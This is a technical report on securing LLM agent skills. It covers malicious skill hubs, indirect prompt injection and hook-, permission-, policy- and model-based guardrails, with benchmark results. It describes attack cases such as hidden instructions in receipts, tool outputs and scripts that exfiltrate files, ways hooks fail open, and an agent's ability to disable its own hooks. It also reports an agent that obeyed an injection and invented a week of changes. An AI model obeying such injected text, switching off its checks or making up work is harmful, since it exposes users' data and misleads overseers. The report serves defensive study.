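# Blocking Guardrails and Drift Detection for LLM Agent Skills

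## How agent skills work and how they go wrong

An agent skill is a folder of written instructions, often with scripts and reference files, that an AI agent loads for a particular kind of task. Skills let people who do not program teach an agent a procedure. They also let strangers put instructions and code into other people's agents, which attackers have done on a large scale since early 2026. Guardrails and drift detectors are two kinds of safeguard for skills in use. A guardrail checks an output or action before it takes effect, then allows it, blocks it, changes it or refers it to a person. A drift detector compares the current state of a skill, its environment or the agent's behaviour with a recorded reference, usually from the time of approval, and raises an alarm when the difference passes a threshold.

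### Agents, tool calls and runtimes

A large language model (LLM) reads and produces text, but cannot open a file or send an email on its own. An LLM agent combines a model with software, called the runtime, that carries out actions the model requests. The model writes a tool call, which is a structured request to act, such as reading a file, running a command or sending a message. The runtime carries out the call and adds the result to the text that the model reads next. This loop repeats until the task is complete. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and the self-hosted open-source assistant OpenClaw all work this way. A session runs from when a person starts the agent until it closes, and may include many user requests. A trajectory is the ordered record of everything the agent did in a run.

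During a session, the model works from a single stretch of text, its context window, which holds the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's requests, the files the agent has opened and the results of its tool calls. Nothing in that text reliably separates instructions from information. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending a query and its values through separate channels, so that a value can never become a command. Li, Wu and colleagues point out in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) that skills have no such separation.

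### What a skill contains and how it loads

Anthropic introduced skills in October 2025 and released the format as an open standard that December. Several dozen products have since adopted it, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Codex. Earlier ways of extending a model were narrower. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI shut down in April 2024, ran on the plugin maker's servers and could perform only the operations in a published list. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard released in November 2024 that lets agents call outside tools, describes each tool in a typed form. A skill, by contrast, is mostly prose, and its scripts often run on the user's machine with the user's permissions.

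Agent Skills' *Specification* requires only one file, SKILL.md. Its short header gives the skill's name and describes, in at most 1,024 characters, what the skill does and when to use it. The instructions follow, in any format. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as templates. To save space in the context window, the agent loads a skill in three stages. At startup, it loads only the name and description of every installed skill, about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). When a request seems to match a description, the agent loads all of that skill's SKILL.md, which has a recommended limit of 5,000 tokens. It opens the other files only when the task requires them.

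An attacker can exploit each stage. Skill names and descriptions go into the system prompt, according to Anthropic's account of the format, so text hidden in a description reaches the model even if the skill is never used. The model chooses skills by reading their descriptions, so a skill's author can influence that choice. In the last stage, the agent can run a script without reading it, because only the script's output enters the context window. Li and colleagues recount a December 2025 demonstration in which a skill was presented as a GIF converter, but its script downloaded and ran ransomware while returning harmless output to the agent.

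The user approves a skill once, at installation, after seeing a description and perhaps the text of SKILL.md. In every later session, the skill can use any action available to the agent. The approval is also tied to the skill's identity rather than to the version the user saw. An optional header field, allowed-tools, lets an author list the tools a skill may use, but the format marks it as experimental. According to Li and colleagues, Claude Code applies the field, while Anthropic's Agent SDK, a kit for building agents, does not read it.

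### An invented example

Suppose a company has a skill named expense-report. An employee asks the agent to file the expenses from a trip to Oslo. The request matches the skill's description, so the agent loads SKILL.md and follows it. The agent reads the receipts in a folder, fetches exchange rates from a web API (an address where one program can query another), runs a script that writes a spreadsheet, and emails the spreadsheet to the finance team.

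*SkillGuard* (Pan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes two planes on which a skill of this kind acts. On the context plane, the skill changes what the agent reads, and so how it reasons. An instruction in SKILL.md to treat every meal under 30 euros as approved alters the spreadsheet, though no single tool call looks odd. On the action plane, the skill leads the agent to take actions such as opening files, contacting a server or sending mail. The paper's guardrail checks each tool call against permissions that the skill declares. An unrelated drift detector from the same year is also called SkillGuard, so this report calls the guardrail "permission SkillGuard" and the drift detector "contract SkillGuard".

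Runtimes support checks through hooks, which are pieces of code that run automatically at fixed points in a session. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* for Claude Code lists a PreToolUse event that fires before a tool call and can block it. In the manual's example, the agent proposes to delete a folder with `rm -rf`. The runtime passes the tool's name and the full command to a short script, which finds `rm -rf` and returns "deny" with a reason. The runtime then blocks the call and shows the model the reason. If the script had found nothing, it would have returned nothing, and the call would still have been subject to the runtime's ordinary permission rules. For the expense skill, a company could put a hook on the mail tool that denies every message to an address outside the company's domain.

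GitHub documents a similar hook for Copilot, and Codex has one as well, but a hook can miss some actions. OpenAI's Codex manual page, *Hooks*, describes PreToolUse as "a guardrail rather than a complete enforcement boundary", because Codex can often do equivalent work through another tool. The hook does not yet catch all shell commands, and it does not catch web searches. A faulty hook can also fail open. If it returns an unsupported decision, such as a request to ask the user, Codex reports an error and continues the call.

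Hooks also help detect drift. Claude Code triggers hooks when a watched file changes, when the configuration of skills changes, and when a session switches to another model.

### Six ways to go wrong

The expense skill may be malicious from the start. A stranger could publish a version that fills in the spreadsheet correctly and also copies the user's saved passwords to a server abroad.

A skill can also cause harm when neither its author nor the employee using it has done anything wrong. In indirect prompt injection, the agent reads content that contains hidden instructions and follows them as if its user had given them. For example, a receipt might contain an instruction, in white text on a white background, to forward the whole folder to an outside address. *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a report from the security company Snyk (Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii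 and colleagues, 2026), found that 17.7% of the skills on one large hub fetch untrusted content from third parties, which exposes them to this attack. Many of these skills are harmless by design.

Some failures happen without an attacker. Models do not act identically on every run. Pan and colleagues say a defence must also cover accidental violations, because an agent may choose an unsafe step while pursuing a legitimate goal. For example, if the spreadsheet were too large to email, the agent might upload it to a public file-sharing site.

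A skill can go wrong without being edited, because the outside services and pages it relies on can change. The exchange-rate service might move to a new address or start quoting euros per krone instead of kroner per euro, and the totals would be wrong. Attackers also exploit this dependence. Li and colleagues describe a June 2026 experiment in which researchers at Air Security submitted a clean skill to a community repository. The skill's instructions sent the agent to a documentation page that the researchers controlled, and they added the payload to that page after the skill had passed review. Every scanner they tried cleared the skill, and they gained control of more than 26,000 agents.

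A skill may change after it is approved, and the old approval still applies. One published example is the skill for Moltbook, a social network for agents. It ran every few hours to check for a new version of itself and instructed the agent to overwrite the installed files if there was one. Whoever ran the website could therefore have sent new instructions to a user base that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues put at 1.5 million.

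Finally, the model can change while SKILL.md stays the same, either because the provider replaces it or because the user selects another. Reported behaviour varies across models given identical attacks through skills. A new model might also skip a confirmation step that the old one always took.

### Skill hubs and how many of their skills are malicious

Most people find skills on public hubs. Some hubs, such as ClawHub, which serves OpenClaw, accept uploads. Others, such as SkillsMP, index skills from public code repositories. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports over 64,000 skills on ClawHub and over 1.6 million on SkillsMP. The large hubs grew without mandatory security review. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account at least a week old could publish on ClawHub.

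*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the most careful count of malicious skills. The researchers collected 98,380 skills from two indexing hubs in January 2026 and scanned their scripts and instructions for 14 suspicious patterns, using a language model to help read the prose. They ran the 4,287 skills that matched in isolated containers stocked with fake credentials, and 762 triggered at least one indicator. Two of the researchers then examined those 762 by hand and confirmed 157 as malicious, meaning that each did something harmful, such as stealing credentials, and that its code pointed to intent rather than a bug. That rate, about one skill in 630, is best read as a lower bound, because the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern were never run and each run stopped after 60 seconds. One actor accounted for 54.1% of the confirmed cases. The hubs removed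 all 157 skills.

ClawHub looked far worse a few weeks later, when an audit by Koi Security found 341 malicious skills among 2,857 (The Hacker News, 2026). Koi named the campaign ClawHavoc. According to *ClawHavoc*, a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, the total had grown to at least 1,184 malicious packages from twelve accounts by 5 February. One account had uploaded 677 of them and another 390. The attackers published 386 on 31 January alone.

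Their usual trick was to get users to install malware themselves, which required no software flaw. The skill came with 500 to 700 lines of plausible documentation, including a "Prerequisites" section that presented the malware as a helper program the skill needed to work. Windows users got a link to a ZIP archive, password-protected to keep antivirus software from scanning its contents, and Mac users got a command to paste into a terminal. An expense-report skill that required users to install a "currency helper" first would fit this pattern.

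Guo and colleagues found a fake prerequisite in 86.3% of 703 malicious skills they collected in the wild. But 81% of the sample came from two accounts, so the figure is limited evidence about attackers in general. It mostly describes one cryptocurrency-theft campaign, and prompt injection hardly appears in it.

The studies also differ in what they count. Snyk's researchers confirmed 76 malicious skills among 3,984, but they did not have time to review everything their scanner flagged. The scanner also reported at least one critical security issue in 13.4% of the skills, but an automated finding still needs someone to confirm it. A user's risk depends heavily on which hub they install from and in which week.

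ClawHub has since added scanning before download. Unit 42, a security research team, still found five malicious skills that the hub had not blocked between February and May 2026. In July, a malicious skill on another hub, skills.sh, passed 1.7 million installations. The hosts took it down within twelve hours of being notified, but as Li and colleagues note, the skill format has no mechanism for removing copies that users have already installed.

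### Measuring a check

A guardrail and a drift detector can each err in two directions, by missing a case they should catch or by raising an alarm over a harmless one. Suppose that the expense agent makes 1,000 tool calls in a month, of which 20 are harmful, and that a guardrail produces these invented counts:

| | Blocked | Allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful calls | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Harmless calls | 49 | 931 | 980 |

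Recall is the share of harmful cases that the check catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it blocks or flags, 49 of 980, or 5%. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct, 18 of 67, or about 27%. Precision is low even though the other two figures look good because harmless cases far outnumber harmful ones, so even a 5% false positive rate produces more false alarms than correct ones. The pattern scan by Liu and colleagues also had low precision, with later checks confirming fewer than 4% of its 4,287 candidates. Tests with staged attacks often also report the attack success rate, the share of attacked runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted.

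All of these results depend on the test cases. Snyk's researchers report 90 to 100% recall for their critical-level detectors and no false positives on 100 popular skills. But the malicious skills in that test were ones the scanner had already flagged, so any it missed could not lower its recall. Zero false positives in 100 skills is also compatible with a true false-positive rate of around 3%. Guo and colleagues measured how much the choice of test cases can change a result. VirusTotal, a service that scans a file with many antivirus engines, ranked near the bottom of the detectors on their full benchmark and at the top on the wild samples alone. Its recall differed by 66 percentage points between the two.

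## Guardrails that enforce permissions and written rules

Some guardrails follow fixed rules, such as a list of what a skill may do or an operator's written policy turned into code. Others use a trained model to judge each action. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same call and facts, so an operator can predict what it will block. This only helps if the rule is right and the runtime applies it every time.

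### The parts of a guardrail

Guardrails differ in where they decide, what evidence they have, which decisions they can return and what happens when they break.

A runtime can check the user's request, a tool call, the tool's result or the final answer. OpenAI's guide to its Agents SDK describes checks that run before and after every tool call, and an output check that runs only on the last agent in a workflow. If one agent drafts a message and hands it to a second, the output check does not run on the first agent's draft.

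A guardrail can also work below the level of tool calls. *AgentBouncer* (2026) intercepts system calls, which are a program's requests to the operating system, such as to open a file or a network connection. Suppose the expense skill's script reads the receipts and then tries to open the user's saved passwords. A check on the tool call covers only the request to run the script, but AgentBouncer can block access to the passwords and let the script continue working on the receipts.

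A guardrail can enforce only rules that it can check with the information it has. For example, the command `python make_sheet.py` doesn't show a Claude Code hook what the script does. With access to the company's records, a guardrail could also check whether the employee went to Oslo, or whether the agent has already filed these receipts.

A Claude Code hook can allow or deny a call, rewrite its arguments, or have the runtime ask the user. OpenAI offers a similar approval step, which pauses the run until a person accepts or rejects the call.

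Guardrails are programs, so they can crash, time out or be missing. According to Anthropic, Claude Code by default continues with a tool call when its hook fails. If an operator mistypes the path to the script, the hook never runs, and the only sign is an error notice in the transcript. Exit code 2 blocks the call, but exit code 1, the Unix convention for failure, normally does not. Since version 2.1.295, an operator can set a hook's `onFailure` field to "block" so that a crash or timeout blocks the call.

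OpenAI's *Quickstart* for its Guardrails library describes the same default. If a check cannot run, for example because its configuration names a nonexistent model, the library returns a "no violation" result and continues. A strict mode raises an error instead. OpenAI calls the permissive default "Fail-Safe Mode", which is unfortunate because "fail-safe defaults" has long meant the opposite in computer security: to refuse anything not explicitly allowed.

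### Complete mediation

That older meaning comes from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder, who in 1975 set out principles for protecting information in computers. Pan and colleagues build permission SkillGuard on fail-safe defaults and two more of those principles, least privilege and complete mediation. Least privilege means a program gets only the permissions its job requires. Complete mediation means the system checks every access, not just the first. Approving a skill at installation to use all of the agent's tools, with no later checks, violates both.

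A reference monitor is a security component that checks every access and cannot be bypassed or altered, so a single unguarded route defeats it. The hook that keeps the expense skill's mail inside the company cannot stop data from leaving if the agent can also run `curl`, a command that sends data over the web. *Kairos* (2026) points out that a monitor at the tool-call layer can check only the actions an agent declares. The paper's system runs the agent in an isolated environment and checks all traffic across the boundary, whichever tool the agent used.

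Configuration errors open smaller gaps. In Claude Code, a hook set to match `mcp__memory`, the name of a server, matches none of that server's tools. The operator has to write `mcp__memory__.*` instead. A hook on the shell tool covers commands that the agent starts through the separate Monitor tool only in version 2.1.314 and later. Anthropic advises operators to use the permission system for a hard limit on shell commands, because the filter that decides whether a hook runs is "best-effort".

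A guardrail must also decide before the action takes effect. OpenAI's SDK can check the user's request in parallel with the agent to save time, but the agent may then send an email before the check flags the request. The guide recommends the blocking mode when starting the agent would be too expensive or risky. A Claude Code hook can also be too late. If its script leaves the decision to a background process and exits, a denial that arrives after the runtime has stopped reading does not block the call. Kairos avoids the timing problem by holding file changes in a staging area and delaying actions that affect other people until there is a decision. The monitor must then tell the agent about any refusal, or the agent would continue as if the held message had been sent.

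Finally, the agent must not be able to change its own guardrail. *Agenra* (2026) describes another rule-based monitor, which lets the agent request actions but not edit the policy or issue approvals. In Claude Code, one line in a settings file disables all of a user's hooks, and the runtime normally picks up edits to hooks automatically. An agent with write access to that file could therefore remove the check on its own actions. Hooks that an administrator installs through managed settings would still run.

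### How permission SkillGuard works

Permission SkillGuard gives each skill a manifest, a file that lists the permissions the skill needs, similar to an Android app's manifest. Contract SkillGuard, an unrelated drift detector from *Skill Drift Is Contract Violation* (2026), checks whether a skill's assumptions about the outside world still hold.

Each manifest entry names a capability, such as reading a file or posting data to the web, and an effect: allow, confirm or deny. An entry can also carry constraints, such as requiring the file to be inside the working folder or forbidding commands that match certain patterns. The capabilities come from a fixed vocabulary covering 21 kinds of object in eight groups, including storage, network, secrets and hardware. To test whether the vocabulary was broad enough, Pan and colleagues read 1,260 skills from SkillsMP. They found explicit instructions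 to act on some resource in 784 of the skills, and the vocabulary covered all but one of the 1,408 objects they recorded.

At the start of a session, the guardrail loads the workspace's default permissions. When the agent loads a skill, the guardrail adds the entries from that skill's manifest. A hook intercepts each tool call and translates it into a capability. This translation is the only part that must be adapted for each agent, because agents use different names for the same tool. The guardrail then looks for an entry with that capability whose constraints fit the call, and applies that entry's effect.

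A manifest for the invented expense skill might produce these decisions:

| Proposed action | Capability | Manifest entry | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a receipt in the trip folder | Read a file | Allow, trip folder only | Runs |
| Open the file of saved passwords | Read a file | Allow, trip folder only | Stopped: wrong folder |
| Get the exchange rate | Call an external API | Allow | Runs |
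| Install a "currency helper" | Install a package | None | Stopped: undeclared |
| Email the spreadsheet to finance | Post to the web | Confirm | The user decides |

For a "confirm" entry, the user can allow the action once, allow it for the session, or deny it. Session approval has the same scope as the entry, so if the entry covers one folder, the approval covers only that folder.

The paper is inconsistent about how the guardrail handles undeclared capabilities. In the description of runtime control, the guardrail refers them to the user, but in the description of enforcement, it blocks them outright. In the experiments, it blocked them.

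Shell commands are harder to check because one command can read files, install software and contact a server. After the guardrail allows a command in principle, it starts a small agent with read-only access. The agent examines the command and any workspace script it refers to, then lists the capabilities they would use. The guardrail checks each capability against the session's permissions, and blocks the command if the analysis fails. At this step permission SkillGuard is no longer purely rule-based, because the check depends on a model reading the script correctly.

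The paper illustrates this with docx, a skill for editing Word documents. The agent unpacks the document, applies the edits with a Python script and repacks it. An attacker adds a line to the skill telling the agent to run `file_backup.py`, which sends the document to the attacker's server, though its name suggests a routine backup. The command alone raises no suspicion because the skill normally runs scripts. The small agent reads the script and finds that it posts data to the web, and the guardrail blocks it because the manifest contains no such permission.

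### The test of permission SkillGuard

Pan and colleagues tested the guardrail on SkillInject, a public benchmark that pairs safe skills with versions containing malicious instructions. Some injections blend in with the skill's own text, like the backup step, and others are obvious. They ran 50 cases of each type on three agents, with and without the guardrail. The paper refers to 50 skills, but its manifests hold 171 entries at an average of 7.4 per skill, which suggests about 23 distinct skills, each used in several cases.

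| Agent and model | Success of blended-in attacks | Success of obvious attacks | Success on the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.0% → 54.0% | 56.0% → 36.0% | 92.9% → 92.9% |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 24.0% → 6.0% | 48.0% → 14.0% | 97.6% → 78.0% |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.0% → 2.0% | 6.0% → 4.0% | 70.7% → 70.7% |
| All three | 35.3% → 20.7% | 36.7% → 18.0% | 87.1% → 80.6% |

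The guardrail cut successful attacks by roughly half, mostly on Gemini CLI and Codex. On Claude Code, each improvement was a difference of only one run, which could easily be chance. Most attacks on Claude Code failed even without the guardrail, partly because the agent refused suspicious instructions and partly because it often didn't finish complicated tasks, including malicious ones.

Only Codex completed fewer tasks with the guardrail, dropping from 40 of 41 to 32. Pan and colleagues call this a slight decrease, but a one-fifth drop would matter to a company that relies on the agent. They suggest that the guardrail blocked legitimate steps whose permissions were missing from the manifest. They measured task success in the runs with blended-in injections, so the figures do not directly show how often the guardrail would obstruct a clean skill.

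Run time also depended on what the agent did after a denial. Claude Code tended to stop, and its average run became 43% shorter. Codex tended to make a new plan, and its runs took almost twice as long. In one case, a user asked for a summary of recent changes in a folder that had no version history. Without the guardrail, the agent spent almost 20 minutes following an injected instruction to create a history, inventing a week of changes and summarising them. With the guardrail on, it reported after 80 seconds that the task was impossible.

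How the manifests were made matters more than any of these numbers. Two researchers read the safe version of each skill, sometimes ran it, and wrote down the permissions it needed. Every injection was therefore tested against a manifest written by honest people who knew what the skill was for. This is a fair test of an attacker who tampers with a good skill after someone has approved its permissions, but a poor test of a stranger who publishes a malicious skill with its own manifest, because the stranger would simply declare the network permission. For example, *ClawHavoc*'s fake helper programs could have come with a manifest that declared permission to install packages.

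The guardrail also approved every declared permission automatically. A real user might have refused some of them, so Pan and colleagues conclude that their results are a lower bound on protection. This holds for declared permissions, but one part of the paper describes referring undeclared ones to the user. If a deployment did that, some users would approve requests that the guardrail blocked in the test, and more attacks could succeed.

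Writing a good manifest is hard even with good intentions. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) cites a benchmark in which coding agents asked to set permissions often left out necessary ones and added unnecessary ones. Missing permissions block legitimate work, as probably happened with Codex, and an attacker can exploit unnecessary ones. *Harnessing Agent Skills* (2026) recommends treating a skill's declaration as a statement of need, which the host's own policy may grant or refuse. Someone at the company then has to decide what an expense skill should be allowed to do, whatever its author asked for.

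### LeanGuard: written rules with a proof

A guardrail can also be built from the operator's policy. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly et al., 2026) translates a company's rules for its customer-service agents into Lean 4, a programming language whose compiler can check mathematical proofs. The guardrail, LeanGuard, checks every proposed tool call against these rules.

A policy contains permits, requirements and prohibitions. LeanGuard allows a call under this condition:

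allow ⇔ (at least one permit holds) ∧ (every applicable requirement holds) ∧ (no applicable prohibition holds) ∧ (no check produced an error)

For the expense skill, a permit could cover sending mail, and two requirements could be that the recipient works at the company and that the employee has confirmed the exact message. A broad permit cannot override an unmet requirement. LeanGuard also denies a call when the evidence needed to check a rule is missing. This closes a common loophole, in which a list of blocked recipients fails to load and a carelessly written program finds no match and sends the message.

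Rules can require that something happened in the previous relevant event, that it happened at least once, or that a condition has held since some event. For example, a rule could allow the agent to change a customer's order only after looking it up. LeanGuard records each permitted call before the tool runs, so a rule that allows only one email still blocks a second if the mail server never responds to the first.

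LeanGuard takes its evidence from the company's database and its own log, never from text the agent has read. In the paper's example, a customer wants to exchange an item, and a tool's output contains a hidden instruction to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. The unguarded agent obeys. LeanGuard denies the call because the card is not on the customer's account and the customer has not confirmed the exchange. It returns the rules the call broke and a hint, the agent asks the customer, and the corrected call goes through.

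Sankar and colleagues prove that LeanGuard's decision matches the formal meaning of the policy for every possible history of calls. Lean checks this proof once, when it builds the policy, so the check does not delay any calls. The proof does not show that the policy itself is right. A language model drafted the Lean rules from the companies' written policies and people corrected them by hand, but the proof would not reveal a rule missed at that stage. The proof also does not cover the code that supplies the facts. *Agenra*, whose core also has Lean proofs, gives the example of a hacked address directory, where the monitor follows its lookup rule correctly but approves the wrong address.

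### What the rules cost in completed work

The researchers tested LeanGuard with five Qwen models on τ²-bench, which simulates customers of a shop, an airline and a telephone company. Each model attempted 278 tasks. Without the guardrail, the agents carried out at least 33 tool calls that the policy forbids, in 28 of 1,390 runs. With it, they carried out none. LeanGuard runs only the calls it has allowed, so this result follows from its design and is less informative than the guardrail's drawbacks.

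Overall task success fell from 72.7% to 70.9% when denials came with reasons, a difference that chance could explain (p = 0.21). Success fell more in the shop, from 73.9% to 66.0%, but rose from 68.8% to 71.2% at the airline and from 73.3% to 75.8% at the telephone company. A repeat with one model and four runs per task gave similar results, with success in the shop falling from 86.9% to 75.0%, so the loss there is probably real. One cause may be a rule that lets the agent modify each order only once, which is stricter than the shop's own policy and stopped 158 calls.

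Agents did better when LeanGuard explained its denials. When it reported only that a call had not run, success across the three companies fell further, to 68.9%, and agents often retried the same call. Giving reasons reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719, and agents more often met the missing requirement and completed the action, though they did so for only 9.1% of denied actions.

Enforcing rules can help an agent complete more tasks. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) reports a benchmark on which short checks of a tool call's arguments and the database raised task success. The checks blocked forbidden actions, some of which would have changed the database so that the agent could no longer finish the task.

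The second test, DTap, covers attacks on agents in several lines of work. In this test, LeanGuard let agents read records but not change them. The success rate of direct attacks, which arrive in the user's request, fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, and that of indirect prompt injection fell from 22.3% to 3.8%. Completion of harmless tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%.

| Domain | Harmless tasks completed | Direct attacks that succeeded |
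|---|---|---|
| Telecom | 75.1% → 75.3% | 55.1% → 2.4% |
| Customer service | 71.1% → 29.0% | 72.4% → 7.2% |
| Medical | 45.9% → 0.3% | 53.8% → 14.2% |
| File system | 22.2% → 3.0% | Not tested |
| Travel | 66.6% → 0.0% | 64.3% → 0.0% |
| Finance | 86.7% → 0.0% | 35.6% → 0.0% |
| Legal | 9.2% → 0.0% | 55.0% → 0.0% |

The telecom result is encouraging because harmless tasks there rarely required changes and the agents lost nothing. In travel and finance, the guardrail stopped the attacks by preventing the agents from doing their work, such as booking flights. Sankar and colleagues acknowledge that these zeros overstate the protection a usable policy would give. The benchmark also left many runs unscored, especially in the medical domain.

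LeanGuard denied 2,728 general shell commands in DTap because it could not determine what they would do, a limitation that matters particularly for skills. Its rules work well when every action is a structured request with named fields, such as a refund with an order number and an amount, but a skill that runs its own scripts has no such fields. An operator can ban the scripts, rewrite them as structured tools, or have a model interpret them, as permission SkillGuard does, and accept the model's errors.

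None of the 289 DTap attacks that still succeeded got a record-changing call through. They did harm through what the agent told the user, such as a false bill amount or a manipulated diagnosis. *NOMOS* (2026) also turns written policies into checks on tool calls. Such checks apply only to actions, so it excludes rules about what an agent may say.

### Misusing a permitted capability

The expense skill's manifest has to let it send mail so that the agent can send the spreadsheet to finance. The same manifest entry also allows the agent to obey a hidden instruction in a receipt to forward the trip folder to an outsider. Pan and colleagues found this failure in their test. An injected instruction told the agent to forward every email in the inbox to another address "for monitoring", and the skill's manifest already allowed it to send mail. In another case, the injection had the agent replace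 politically sensitive words in a document, which required only the permissions that any editing task needs.

A more specific rule would stop the agent from forwarding the folder outside the company. Pan and colleagues propose limiting network permissions to named domains or addresses, and the company's hook on the mail tool applies such a limit. But the hidden text could instead contain an instruction to send the folder to a dishonest colleague, whose company address the rule allows. Limiting recipients to the finance team would block this too, though it would also stop employees from copying in a manager.

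Whether a permission is excessive depends on what the user asked for. If an employee asks only for the total cost of the Oslo trip, the expense skill does not need to send email. *SkillScope* (2026) therefore tests skills against particular tasks, and found that 6,590 of 68,312 real skills, almost one in ten, took actions that went beyond the task. In tests, SkillScope's restrictions removed 88.56% of these excessive actions, and the legitimate tasks could still be completed. The restrictions would not help when the task requires sending an email.

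Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), in *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, describe the same gap with refunds. A refund below the agent's authorized limit passes the access check even if company practice calls for a manager's approval. Their framework adds the owner's rules about when an action is appropriate and a description of the action's consequences, such as whether anyone can reverse it. The strictest of the resulting verdicts (permit, review or deny) applies. This turns more of the owner's expectations into rules, but someone still has to think of each one beforehand, and Kaul and colleagues do not claim that the framework defends against prompt injection.

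Asking the user for permission covers some of the cases that nobody foresaw, if the prompt gives the user enough information to decide. An employee who has just told the agent to file expenses expects a request to send mail. If the request doesn't show the recipient and attachments, the employee has no reason to refuse it. Even a complete prompt would not reveal that the exchange rate was inverted and the spreadsheet total was wrong.

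## Guardrails that use a model to judge each action

A rule that restricts the expense skill's email to company addresses allows both emailing the spreadsheet to finance and emailing the trip folder to a dishonest colleague. The two actions differ in what the employee asked for and where the instruction came from. An operator can't write a rule for every such case, so some guardrails pass the context to a trained model and have it judge the proposed action.

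### From context to verdict

The judging model, or guard, usually reads the user's request *u*, the history *H* of earlier actions and their results, the proposed tool call *a* and, where available, the descriptions *T* of the tools. Mou, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *ToolSafe*, write its judgement at step *t* as

y_t = f(a_t, H_t, u, T)

where y_t is one of three labels: safe, controversial or unsafe. Other guards produce a score and compare it with a threshold. Suppose a guard scores the email with the trip folder at 0.85, an email that copies in the employee's manager at 0.4, and the ordinary email to finance at 0.1. A threshold of 0.7 blocks only the first. A threshold of 0.3 would catch subtler attacks, but would also stop employees from copying in their managers. Labels leave the operator with the same choice, because a "controversial" call can count as either a pass or a block.

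When a model judges each action, the operator can no longer predict what the guardrail will block. The model also reads text that an attacker may have written, since the history includes receipts, web pages and the skill itself.

### Checking text and checking actions

A guard can check what the agent writes or what it proposes to do. A check on the reply alone would miss the error if the expense agent told the employee "Your expenses are filed" while its tool call sent the folder to the wrong person.

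In *RAIL Guard*, Verma, Prasun and Kumar (2026) compared checking an agent's text with checking its tool calls. They work for Responsible AI Labs, which makes the guardrail, so the results are the developer's own. They wrote 400 scenarios in which an agent could call tools, covering financial transactions, healthcare data, email, files and databases, and system administration. Three annotators agreed on which scenarios were safe. Four models ran every scenario under four conditions. The first had no check. In the second, a check on the agent's text decided whether its tool call could run. In the third, the guard examined the call itself, with its arguments, the user's request and the agent's reasoning. The fourth added feedback so that an agent could revise its plan after a block.

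| Check | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.3 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | All four | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.0% | 16.8% | 8.0% | 9.6% | 10.6% | – |
| Text only | 7.2% | 14.0% | 2.4% | 8.8% | 8.1% | 2.0% |
| Action | 5.2% | 13.2% | 6.8% | 5.6% | 7.7% | 2.2% |
| Action, with revision | 4.4% | 14.0% | 6.0% | 4.0% | 7.1% | 1.7% |

The model columns give the rate of unsafe tool calls. Every figure in them is a multiple of 0.4%, which suggests that each model faced 250 dangerous scenarios per condition. If so, unsafe calls fell from 106 in 1,000 to 81 with the text check, 77 with the action check and 71 with revision. The paper's headline reduction of 33% is for revision, which still let two-thirds of the unsafe calls through.

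The test doesn't show that checking actions works better than checking text. On average, the two differ by about four cases in 1,000, which chance could easily explain (p = 0.744). Results varied widely between models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the text check did much better than the action check. Verma and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency not to make a tool call after refusing in text, so checking its text predicts its actions. For GPT-5.2 and Gemini, the text check made little difference.

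A model that behaves well in text doesn't necessarily behave well with tools either. In a separate test of written answers, GPT-5.3 fell below the researchers' quality threshold less often than GPT-5.2 (9.4% against 17.0%), but it made twice as many unsafe tool calls. OpenAI designed GPT-5.3 for coding with tools, which may make it more likely to act in general.

Neither check seemed to reduce task completion much. It stayed between 70% and 71% in all four conditions, although one chart's caption gives a range of 34 to 38%, which it also describes as stable. After a block, agents revised their plans 31 times and never switched to a different unsafe call.

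### ToolSafe: a guard that explains its verdict

Mou and colleagues built a guard model, TS-Guard, that judges each tool call before it runs. It writes a short analysis of the history and then makes three judgments: whether the user's request is harmful, whether the proposed call is connected to an instruction that a third party planted, and whether the call itself is safe, controversial or unsafe. The training reward for each example was 1, minus a third for each wrong judgment. The researchers trained the model on 2,193 labelled steps from recorded agent runs, and tested it and seven other models on 7,188 more.

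The test steps come from three older benchmarks. In AgentHarm, the user openly asks for something harmful. In Agent Security Bench (ASB), attackers inject instructions, and some of the tools are harmful. In AgentDojo, the user's task is innocent, but the data the agent reads contains an injection. The paper gives each guard's accuracy and recall, which can be used with the number of steps to calculate how many harmless calls it flagged. The table lists recall, then the false positive rate, counting "controversial" as unsafe.

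| Guard | AgentHarm | ASB | AgentDojo |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, a general model | 96% / 78% | 60% / 29% | 100% / 62% |
| Llama Guard 3, a classifier for text | 81% / 18% | 15% / 8% | 22% / 4% |
| ShieldAgent-THU, a guard for agents | 96% / 91% | 52% / 37% | 97% / 54% |
| TS-Guard | 97% / 46% | 94% / 4% | 89% / 7% |

The first three guards caught most calls that served an openly harmful request, but did worse under injection. Llama Guard 3 missed about four-fifths of the unsafe calls in the two injection benchmarks. GPT-4o caught every unsafe call in AgentDojo, but also flagged 62% of the harmless ones. Mou and colleagues conclude that an injection anywhere in the history makes many guards flag whatever the agent does next. For the expense skill, one poisoned receipt could lead such a guard to also block the legitimate email to finance.

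TS-Guard largely avoids both problems on the injection benchmarks. Its ASB score is weaker evidence than its score on the other benchmark, because its training data included other parts of ASB. TS-Guard also flagged 46% of the harmless calls in AgentHarm, a weakness that isn't visible in the paper's summary scores. This may matter less than it seems, because a harmless step can still belong to a harmful task. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so its scores are a poor guide to how well a current general model would judge.

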